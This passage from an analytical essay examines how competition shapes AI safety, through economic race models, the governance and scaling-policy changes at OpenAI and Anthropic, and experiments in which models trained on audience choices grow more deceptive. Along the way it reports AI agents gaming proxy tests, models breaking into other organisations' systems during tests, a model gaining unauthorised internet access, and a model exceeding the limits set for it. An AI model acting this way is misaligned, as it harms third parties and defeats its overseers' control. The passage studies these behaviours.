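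Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that as an industry splits into more firms, each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety. A year earlier, Polborn, one of the three researchers, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In his model, two rivals are the worst case, and further rivals make everyone more careful.

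In Polborn's model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but beyond an unknown point it destroys everyone. This risk depends only on the least restricted technology, so a developer that is more careful than its rivals reduces its own chance of winning and makes nobody safer. In every stable outcome, all the developers are equally reckless.

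How reckless developers are depends on how much a small technological advantage improves their chance of winning. The table applies Polborn's formula to developers who value winning a tenth as much as they fear a catastrophe. A developer whose technology is 10 per cent stronger than its only rival's wins 57 per cent of the time in one column and 95 per cent of the time in the other.

| Number of developers | Risk of catastrophe if a 10% advantage wins 57% of the time | Risk if it wins 95% of the time |
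|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

Two developers who would much rather lose than die can therefore end up accepting a 42 per cent chance of dying. These are the most careful stable outcomes. It is also always stable for everyone to drop all restrictions, because no developer can reduce the risk alone.

The risk falls as more developers join because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to beat nine rivals than to beat one, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each developer. Polborn's result requires that no developer value winning more than it fears a catastrophe.

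The two papers probably disagree because they add firms in different ways. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, whereas new firms in Polborn's model don't reduce the resources of existing ones. Suppose an industry has 120 engineers working on speed, and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of them. If there are two firms with 60 each, moving one engineer from safety to speed raises a firm's chance by 0.41 percentage points. If the same 120 engineers are spread evenly across four firms, the move raises it by 0.62 points, so each firm has more reason to shift engineers away from safety. But if two new firms arrive with 60 engineers each, the move raises it by only 0.31 points.

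A start-up founded by researchers from an existing AI company fits the fixed-pool case better, at least until it can train people and buy chips that nobody else would have bought. A company that enters with new money and new data centres is more like Polborn's newcomers. So we can't judge how dangerous the race is from the number of AI companies alone.

### Rivals who can watch each other

Real firms can change their speed repeatedly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than the firms can go. There is no danger unless the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, which creates a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. "Pacing" means keeping level with safety research, and "racing" means going at full speed.

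Suppose each firm's profits grow 5 percentage points a year faster if both race than if both pace, and that a firm whose rival is racing adds 8 points a year by racing too. The first figure is lower because each firm's progress reduces the other's profits. Suppose too, for simplicity, that the risk is the same however far the firms are ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh's results then imply that if the risk is below 5 per cent a year, the firms can't sustain pacing and will race. Between 5 and 8 per cent, racing and pacing are both stable. Above 8 per cent, only pacing is stable.

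This is the same pattern as in the two-firm example, except when the risk is low. Both firms in that example regretted the race, but here they prefer it if the risk is below 5 per cent a year, because the extra growth is worth more to them than the profits they might lose. A risk of 4 per cent a year adds up to about one in three over a decade, yet neither firm would want a rule to stop them. Most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the firms, so a race that both firms prefer can still be terrible for the public. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the losses to society.

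In the middle range, each firm can deter the other from breaking the agreement by threatening to race forever if it does. Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and the firms are more patient. But the firms have to start before safety falls too far behind. After that, the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing.

Fudenberg and Koh also calculate what happens if a leader in this middle range slows down while its rival keeps racing. In one numerical example, the value of the leader's future profits falls by only about 1.5 per cent. The parameters are invented, so this doesn't estimate the cost to a real company, but it shows that a race can be stable even when slowing down costs little. The firms race because the model assumes that they maximise profit. Many real firms have enough slack to give up 1.5 per cent and survive.

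Agreements are harder to keep if a firm can develop a model in secret, because it can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay between developing a model and deploying it is short enough. Information therefore makes the race safer in this model, although it made the race more dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice*. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn. That assumption seems more realistic for companies that will compete for years, though it would matter less if one breakthrough settled the contest.

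### The prize and the shared danger

A firm might go too fast because it wants to beat its rivals to the prize, or because they bear part of the danger it creates. The two-firm example suggests that the first motive can matter more. Suppose the firms agree to split the prize equally whoever wins, and each still loses 60 in a catastrophe. Against a slow rival, a firm can now expect 44.5 by going slowly and 29.65 by going fast. Against a fast rival, going slowly is still slightly better, at 29.65 against 28. Neither firm now has a reason to race, even though going fast is as dangerous as before.

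Gan (2026) makes this comparison with a more detailed model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three labs develop AI through a "takeoff period", which begins with systems that automate machine-learning engineering and ends with systems that surpass human scientists in every field. When the labs race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they all moved at the speed that was best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 4.1 per cent.

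If Gan removes the contest for the prize first, more than 90 per cent of this gap in risk disappears. That share depends on the order of removal, because labs that ignore the harm they do to one another also find the prize more tempting. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them scenario inputs, not estimates. He also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then works out how strongly speed must affect the odds of winning for them to choose this. The model is therefore not evidence that labs will race this fast. When he assumes a takeoff of less than about 13 months, or a full-speed risk below about 12 per cent, no strength of that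 effect would lead labs to choose a half share.

The model is more useful for understanding why time matters. Gan assumes that each month of safety research at the usual rate makes every later stage about 8 per cent less dangerous, so a slower lab knows more when it reaches the most dangerous stage. If labs learned nothing from safety research, going slowly could increase the risk, because dangerous systems would stay in use for longer. Most of the difference between 75 and 4.1 per cent depends on researchers learning a lot during a delay.

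A race can also be dangerous without reducing the share of resources that goes to safety. The labs in Gan's model always use 5 per cent of their computing power for safety, and the harm comes from having too little time. If they all kept racing, raising that share to 25 per cent would lower the risk only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. A company may therefore truthfully report a growing safety budget and still be moving much too fast.

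Gan is less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about a single lab's restraint. When one lab adopts the slower speed, its rivals slow only part of the way, and under some kinds of prize they may not help at all. The effect of adding rivals again depends on how the danger grows. If the industry's total danger stays the same when a lab joins, each lab races harder. If each new lab adds its own danger, individual labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

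Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its discoveries immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would make every lab's systems more capable, so each lab would bear all the danger its research added. The labs would slow to the coordinated speed. Gan acknowledges that real open-source releases come late and leave much out, so the scenario is mainly another illustration of how much the race depends on the chance of getting ahead.

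### Can prices discipline a misaligned AI?

So far, the danger has depended on how firms choose to develop AI. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) instead considers AI agents that don't do what their owners intend. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, but the views in the paper are his own. In his model, firms give computing capacity to agents that pursue both the firm's profit and a "proxy score". An agent may divert capacity from useful work to raise its score, for example by passing a test without doing the work the test was meant to measure.

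Prices discourage this. Suppose the agents at every software company divert a lot of capacity. With less useful AI to work with, the companies want fewer engineers, and engineers' wages fall. This makes it more profitable to combine an engineer with the useful AI that remains. Since the agents pursue profit to some extent, they shift some capacity back to useful work. (An agent that pursued only its score would ignore all this.)

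The risk of a shared disaster weakens the discipline. Pinter assumes that diversion makes such a disaster more likely, and that the disaster would reduce profits but not the agents' scores. Suppose another hour of useful work is worth 10 points to an agent and another hour of gaming a test is worth 9, so the agent does the work. A 40 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys half of all income would reduce the value of the useful hour to 8 points, and the agent would game the test instead. If every agent did this, a disaster would become more likely. An economy can therefore have two stable states, one with little diversion and high profits and the other with a lot of diversion and low profits.

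Owners can pay to check their agents' work, but this doesn't necessarily make people better off. When all firms check more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and the agents have more reason to divert capacity. Shifting some spending from AI capacity to checking can work better. Private investors may also build too much AI capacity because they ignore the risk it creates for others. In Pinter's example with two industries, however, one gets too little. If one AI system controls the agents of many firms, it has more reason to avoid a shared disaster, but it also gains more from the lower wages that diversion causes, so concentration can increase or reduce diversion.

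Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible numbers. Their central estimates imply a single stable state with fairly little diversion, and little extra diversion because of the shared danger "(for now)". Their pessimistic scenarios can imply much larger losses. He presents the exercise as exploratory, and it is not reassuring, because its figures for how often AI agents misuse computing power are language models' answers rather than measurements. If the models were misaligned, there would be reason to distrust those answers.

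### Where does the game come from?

The race models make Marx's claim that competition compels firms more precise, because they specify how large the prize or the danger has to be before a firm spends less on safety. But each model takes the players and the prize they want as given, while critical theorists want to know why the players want that prize and why it takes the form it does.

In Marx's example, the innovator's extra gain disappeared once the rest of the trade had copied his method. A prize of 100 for the winner and nothing for the loser is realistic only if nobody can copy the winner, or if the winner has locked in its customers by the time others do. Whether either condition holds depends partly on the technology, but also on patents, trade secrets, control of chips and whether governments let one company keep the proceeds, most of which people can change. The two firms that split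 the prize went slowly, even though they had the same technology and the same fears as before.

The law also affects how much a company's owners lose in a catastrophe. If they can lose only what they invested, they might lose 60 in a catastrophe that kills strangers. A rule that made them pay for the damage might raise that loss to 250, which is enough to turn the dilemma into a coordination problem.

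The players' aims matter most in Polborn's model, where the player who most wants to win determines how careful everyone can be. Polborn quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who feared that an atomic bomb might set off an explosion of the ocean. Compton's first thought was that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. In the model, a developer run by someone that cautious makes nobody safer if a rival wants victory more. So if the selection claim is right and competition promotes people who love winning, a single such person could limit how careful everyone else in the industry can be. Polborn can represent this by having one player value winning more, but he doesn't try to explain why that player does.

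Critical theorists can't supply the numbers either. Knowing that competition drives two companies doesn't tell them whether each would lose 60 or 250 in a catastrophe, so they can't say whether one company's promise to slow down would help. The players don't have to be capitalists, since Compton and his German counterparts worked for governments. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. RAND, an American research organisation, has built a mathematical model of the international race to AGI.

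## Have AI companies behaved as the argument predicts?

The race models don't show how large real companies think the prize and the danger are. But OpenAI and Anthropic have had to choose between money and caution many times, and those choices are better evidence than what they say. If competition drives them the way critical theorists think it does, four things should have happened.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
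|---|---|
| A company loosens its limits on profit as it needs more capital | It raises the capital and keeps the limits |
| Its safety commitments come to depend on what rivals do | It keeps unconditional commitments when rivals have none |
| Cautious staff leave, or others outweigh them | Cautious staff stay and win arguments that cost the company money |
| No company accepts costly restraint alone | A company gives up a lot of money, or its lead, while its rivals carry on |

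The first prediction comes from the premise that a firm's survival depends on profit, including the profit investors expect. The second and fourth come from the compulsion claim, and the third comes from the selection claim. The companies' record can't show whether the formation claim is true, because nobody measured what people at these companies wanted before they joined the industry.

Anyone who writes these predictions down in late 2026 already knows some of the results, so a correct prediction is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2015. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports slightly earlier predictions, from a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. "Competitive dynamics", the study's term for race dynamics, tied for the highest expected severity, and the experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing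 a catastrophe within five years. However, they were predicting harm, not how companies would rewrite their own rules.

### How OpenAI lost its cap on profits

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. Its founders wrote in *Introducing OpenAI* that this left them "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By March 2019 they had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so they created a subsidiary that could take money from investors but capped their returns. The first investors could get back up to 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the non-profit, which kept control. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

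The cap was generous, since someone who invested $10 million could take out $1 billion before it applied. It would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, but the founders had that outcome in mind.

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this, and investors had no vote. But Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them stood to make money from a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

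This is close to what Mau means by economic power. Microsoft's offer meant that the board could soon have had authority over a company with hardly any staff, even though Microsoft gave it no orders. However, the board never said that it had dismissed Altman for moving too fast. The episode shows that a non-profit board couldn't overrule its staff and its largest investor together, but not quite that the pursuit of profit prevailed over safety concerns.

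OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' profit. Altman had explained in *Evolving OpenAI's Structure* that the cap made sense when one developer seemed likely to dominate, but not when there were many. The Japanese investor SoftBank had also reserved the right to invest less if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. The non-profit received about 26 per cent of the new company's shares and kept the power to appoint its board. It had planned to give up that power, but changed its mind after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

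OpenAI loosened its limits on profit twice, each time when it needed more capital, and the second time its chief executive cited the number of rivals as a reason. Competition doesn't fully explain the need for capital, because a developer without rivals would also have needed expensive chips. But such a developer could have bought them more slowly, so competition does help explain why OpenAI needed the money so quickly.

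### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic fits the first prediction less well. It never had a profit cap to remove, but it did have rules about who controls the company, and it has kept most of that control away from investors.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes how the company is governed. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. On most other matters, a company set up by the co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes through a single special share. Amazon owns nearly 15 per cent of Anthropic and Google about 13 per cent, according to Mint's *Anthropic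 shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*, but as strategic partners they hold shares without normal voting rights.

Investors accepted this. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some of them might value the shares less because of the public-benefit duty. Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) reported that Anthropic sold its shares in November for $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had hoped for. Nobody knows what buyers would have paid for an ordinary company with the same products, so there may still have been a discount. But the need for capital didn't force Anthropic to give outside shareholders control.

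The arrangement protects the public less than it protects the founders. The duty to balance interests doesn't specify how much weight each interest gets, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it. Someone whose hospital loses power because of an AI accident can't. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Most of these people own Anthropic shares, so they would lose money if caution lowered the price. (The employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which reduces the conflict.)

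### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its most dangerous models need. The clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

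Anthropic made a larger change ten months later. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

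Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". According to the policy, if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

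This is nearly the compulsion claim in a company's own words, except that Anthropic says it fears a more dangerous world rather than its own bankruptcy. Either fear would lead to the same conduct, so the conduct can't show which one moved Anthropic. In either case, competition changed the policy before any rival had forced Anthropic to choose. Marx's innovator similarly adopted the new method before anyone had undercut him.

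When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it also gave reasons that have less to do with rivals. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger level. For example, Anthropic's models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. The US federal government had become less interested in regulation. And a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that the old policy implied for later models. Anthropic cited a RAND report which said that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

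Rivalry matters even to the reason that looks purely technical. A company without rivals would have faced the same scientific uncertainty and the same hackers. But the old policy required Anthropic to stop if it couldn't provide the safeguards, and to stay stopped until it could. Being unable to provide them was a reason to change the policy only because Anthropic wasn't willing to stop for that long while others continued.

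The change was less abrupt than it sounds, because a version from 2024 already had a footnote under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same danger level without them. Version 3.0 also added duties, including a public report on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. An appendix commits Anthropic to following its industry-wide recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing so. In the two-firm race, this is the right policy for a firm that would lose 250 in a catastrophe, because such a firm does best by copying its rival.

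Anthropic can also point to evidence that competition raised standards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's first one within a few months, and some companies copied its filters against questions about biological weapons. These examples support Amodei's "Race to the Top", but only for early safeguards that Anthropic says it could adopt on its own "at reasonable costs". Anthropic itself expects it to stop working when safeguards become expensive, which is when the critical theorists expected trouble.

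Anthropic soon revised version 3.0 as well, making four revisions by 8 July 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Some of these revisions may have been minor, but a voluntary policy that a company can rewrite every couple of months is mostly a public statement of what the company currently intends.

The evidence supports the second prediction more than the others. Both companies now make some commitments conditional on what their rivals do, and both have stated in writing that their rivals are the reason.

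### Who leaves and who stays

Jacob Coxon, who trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic before he had worked there long enough to use his stock options, which let employees buy shares at a fixed price. In a post on 8 September 2026, quoted by Kim in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, Coxon wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Anthropic's shares were trading on the stock market about ten weeks after the post.

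Coxon's resignation suggests how a company could lose cautious people without forcing them out. Stock options reward those who stay, so the people most willing to quit are those who care most about something other than money. Like the resignations Bengio recommends, this is selection only in a loose sense, because competition makes staying lucrative but doesn't remove anyone.

One resignation can't show that the process is happening. thezvi puts Anthropic's staff at about 5,300. Suppose that 1,000 of them share Coxon's fears, and that 100 of these and 430 of the other 4,300 leave in a year. Both groups would lose 10 per cent of their members, so the departures would not make the company less cautious. But newspapers would have 100 resignations over safety to write about, and would ignore the 430 people who left for other reasons. To test the selection claim, someone would need to know the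 leaving rates of both groups and whom the company hired and promoted.

Some cautious people remain at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over fears about safety, and current employees of AI companies have since invited him to speak. He told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that these employees constantly discuss whether they should stop and whether they are "the good guys". That they keep working while discussing this fits the compulsion claim better than the selection claim.

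In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals bear more directly on selection because the company made the decision. The three posted a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they feared the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

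Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or the three researchers are right, because OpenAI hasn't published what it thinks they disclosed, and the researchers say it never told them in writing. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* adds that the company suspected them of leaking its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. The three had warned colleagues that some possible new designs could make AI systems more capable but harder to understand.

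Even if OpenAI's account is completely accurate, competition may have played a part. A model's design is a trade secret because rivals could copy it. A strict rule against discussing designs is easy for most employees to follow, but hardest for safety researchers who want outsiders to check whether a new design is dangerous. Anthropic has a similar rule. It agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's, but it excluded model designs from what its employees should share with them. Two rivals with different leaders both guard the same secret, so their leaders' temperaments probably aren't the main reason.

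The 2023 letter from OpenAI's staff shows another way caution can be overridden. Nearly all of them sided with Altman against the board, and that pressure could have outweighed directors who were no more timid or weak than most. But the signatories had several motives, including their shares, loyalty to Altman and anger at a board that had explained very little, so the letter can't establish that people who favoured speed had taken over the company.

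Anthropic's history further complicates the selection claim. Its founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly over disagreements about safety. Their departure may have made OpenAI less cautious, but they stayed in the industry and now run one of its largest companies, a serious rival to OpenAI. A market can therefore push cautious people out of one firm and reward them at another, while making the race between the two firms worse.

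### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the summer and autumn of 2026, which the fourth prediction seems to rule out. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It then paused some of its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for several weeks.

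OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training of its most capable models, after one of them got limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The incident happened on 20 September, so the pause lasted eleven days at most.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits people gave it in internal tests. This was probably the most expensive of these decisions, because it affected sales as well as research. A week before the news came out, Anthropic had released Opus 5.5, which thezvi judged clearly the best model available until OpenAI's next models arrived, so OpenAI could have used a new product at the time.

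Neither company waited for the other to agree, so the prediction is false if it means that no company will ever slow down alone. A defender of the argument could reply that the prediction covers only "costly" restraint, but should then say how costly it has to be. Otherwise, any pause could be dismissed as not costly enough.

The companies gave up little by pausing training, because the pauses lasted only days or weeks and they kept selling their existing models. The shelved model is better evidence against the prediction, but it is also limited. A model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, since a customer who asks an AI agent to tidy one folder doesn't want it to change the payroll too. OpenAI would give up more by withholding a model that customers wanted but that endangered other people, and its decision to shelve this one doesn't show whether it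 would do that.

OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume training. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, announced on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

### Why would a company seeking profit pause?

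The simplest explanation is conscience. The people who run these companies say that AI could kill everyone, and they may have acted on that belief when their own systems misbehaved. The record is consistent with this explanation, but several other motives would have led to the same decisions.

Liability is one explanation for the companies' caution. Moran mentions a lawsuit in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. A company whose agents break into someone's computers for the first time can call it an accident. If it changes nothing and the same thing happens again, that defence becomes much harder to make. Fear of lawsuits explains caution best when there are identifiable victims, as there were at Hugging Face. It explains the caution over GPT-6.1 Astra less directly, because the model had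 hurt nobody outside the company, but releasing it after the internal tests would have left a damaging written record.

The risk of public backlash and regulation gives companies another reason to pause. Anthropic's prospectus warns that a serious incident involving *any* company's frontier AI could bring a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Each company therefore has a selfish reason to avoid a scandal, although its competitors would bear part of the damage.

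The coming share sales could have pushed the companies towards speed or caution. Mills reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, and faced pressure to keep offering better models to justify them. She also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, which they will have to earn back. These pressures favour speed, but a company about to sell shares also has an unusually strong reason to avoid bad news.

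Suppose a pause lowers the chance of a scandal by one percentage point, and the scandal would wipe 20 per cent off the company's value. Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion at the offer price, so the pause would be worth about $2.8 billion to its shareholders. News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) puts the company's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, or $1.3 billion a week. Pausing some training for a few weeks would lose little of that revenue, if any. On these figures, even an owner who cared only about money would approve the pause. The change in risk and the size of the fall are invented, but they don't seem excessive for a company whose models have just broken into other people's computers.

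The timing fits this explanation, because Anthropic had confidentially submitted a draft of its prospectus on 1 June, before any of the pauses (Anthropic, 2026). This doesn't show that the share sale caused Anthropic's pause, but it does mean that the pause isn't clear evidence that the company acted on conscience.

If liability, reputation and the share sale were enough to produce the pauses, the pauses are consistent with the careful version of the critical-theory argument. That version applies only when what is profitable differs from what people need, and for a few weeks in 2026 the two may have been the same. The pauses still refute the claim that competition always favours speed.

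We could distinguish conscience from the other motives only if a pause cost the company more than any scandal it could plausibly prevent. The evidence would be stronger if no court or newspaper was likely to notice the danger. Neither company has yet publicly faced that choice, so we can't say how it would behave.

### How long could Anthropic afford to wait?

Outsiders can estimate Anthropic's slack from its prospectus and share sale, which is rarely possible for an AI company. At the end of June 2026 it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. It expected about $79.4 billion from the public share sale in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mint reports that it raised another $26 billion privately. The total is about $237 billion, minus whatever it spent from July onwards.

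In October Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $81 billion a year. If it delayed its next model by three months and every customer stopped paying for those months, it would lose about $20 billion, which is less than a tenth of its money. A real delay would surely cost much less in the short term, because most customers would keep using the existing models. Competition therefore doesn't force Anthropic to release a model three months early, and doing so would be its own choice.

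Over a longer period, Anthropic has much more to pay. It has promised to spend about $895 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure, of which only about $70 billion is due within a year. If its revenue stayed at $81 billion a year and every dollar went towards the remaining $825 billion, paying it off would take about ten years. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report on some of these contracts, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. It has to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of $252 billion "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic isn't yet reliably profitable. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and Goldman Sachs expects it to take until 2030 to generate more cash in a year than it spends.

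So Anthropic can afford to stop growing for months but not for many years. Nobody compelled it, in the strict sense, to sign these contracts. It signed them because it expected to grow and didn't want rivals to get the computing power first, but now it must grow to pay for them. A firm can begin with a good deal of slack and use it to make itself market dependent, much like a merchant who could have retired to a cottage but borrows heavily to buy ten more ships.

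This doesn't mean it must train more dangerous models, because it could use the computing power to serve more customers with its existing models or for safety research that makes them more useful. Whether customers would pay enough for older models depends on what its rivals release, so competition also affects this choice.

On 19 November, the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." The prospectus seems more cautious. thezvi reads it to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators in but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve itself. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School,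 says the company is asking investors to fund a race "while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety".

The two statements aren't strictly inconsistent. Anthropic could withhold a model until it is confident in it and still refuse to slow its research while others continue. The two documents also had different purposes. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders can't later complain that nobody warned them, while a speech on listing day is meant to inspire. But Amodei's promise doesn't specify how confident Anthropic must be, or who besides Anthropic will judge.

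Anthropic's founders can keep the promise if they want to, because their special share prevents outside shareholders from outvoting them and the company has plenty of money for the next year or so. If they rush out a dangerous model during that time, they may be able to blame their rivals but not their shareholders.

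## Do AI models become more deceptive when they compete?

The formation claim is easier to test on AI models than on the people who build them. Researchers can measure how often a model misleads people, reward it for beating a rival, and then measure again. The results could show whether competitive reward can produce the conduct that critics complain about, but they wouldn't show that markets change human beings, who learn very differently from models.

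The two main ways to change a language model's behavior are training and prompting. Training changes the numbers inside the model that determine its answers, so the effect carries over to new conversations. A prompt is the text someone gives the model to work from, and it doesn't change those numbers. If a model lies after being trained to win customers, the training may have changed its dispositions, whereas a model that lies because its prompt tells it to make money at any cost may only be following instructions.

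### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, a model wrote two pitches. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played 20 customers with different personalities, each of whom chose a pitch. El and Zou trained the pitch-writing model to be more likely to produce the winning pitch and the reasoning it had written beforehand. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the customers thought of both pitches.

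The prompts included instructions to be honest. The sales prompt instructed the model to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description". Each model got the same prompt before and after training, so obedience to the prompt can't explain a change in its behaviour.

El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates and news stories, and had GPT-4o check the messages for problems. These are the results for the second training method:

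| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained self | Problem | Messages with the problem before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
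| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. A post about a bombing in Pakistan reported 80 deaths instead of 78. The share of campaign statements containing populist language, such as "fight for the people", rose from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama. Posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal acts also became more common, but stayed below 2 per cent.

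The paper's summary makes these changes sound larger than they are. It reports a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's increase from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. That rise is too large to attribute to chance, but Llama's disinformation fell from about 80 posts to 57 while it became better at winning likes. The summary also pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 per cent rise is Llama's increase from about 23 misleading pitches to 27, which could easily be chance.

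Better evidence comes from repeating the experiment with a second audience, whose members were defined only by age, sex, income and a few similar traits. Misrepresentation rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience, which suggests a small but real effect. Populist language also rose in all eight, though it isn't necessarily deceptive. With the second audience, disinformation about candidates didn't increase on average, and encouragement of dangerous acts fell slightly.

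The measure of disinformation is also crude. GPT-4o flagged any number that wasn't in the source, so the measure would treat true figures from elsewhere as disinformation and miss lies that contain no numbers.

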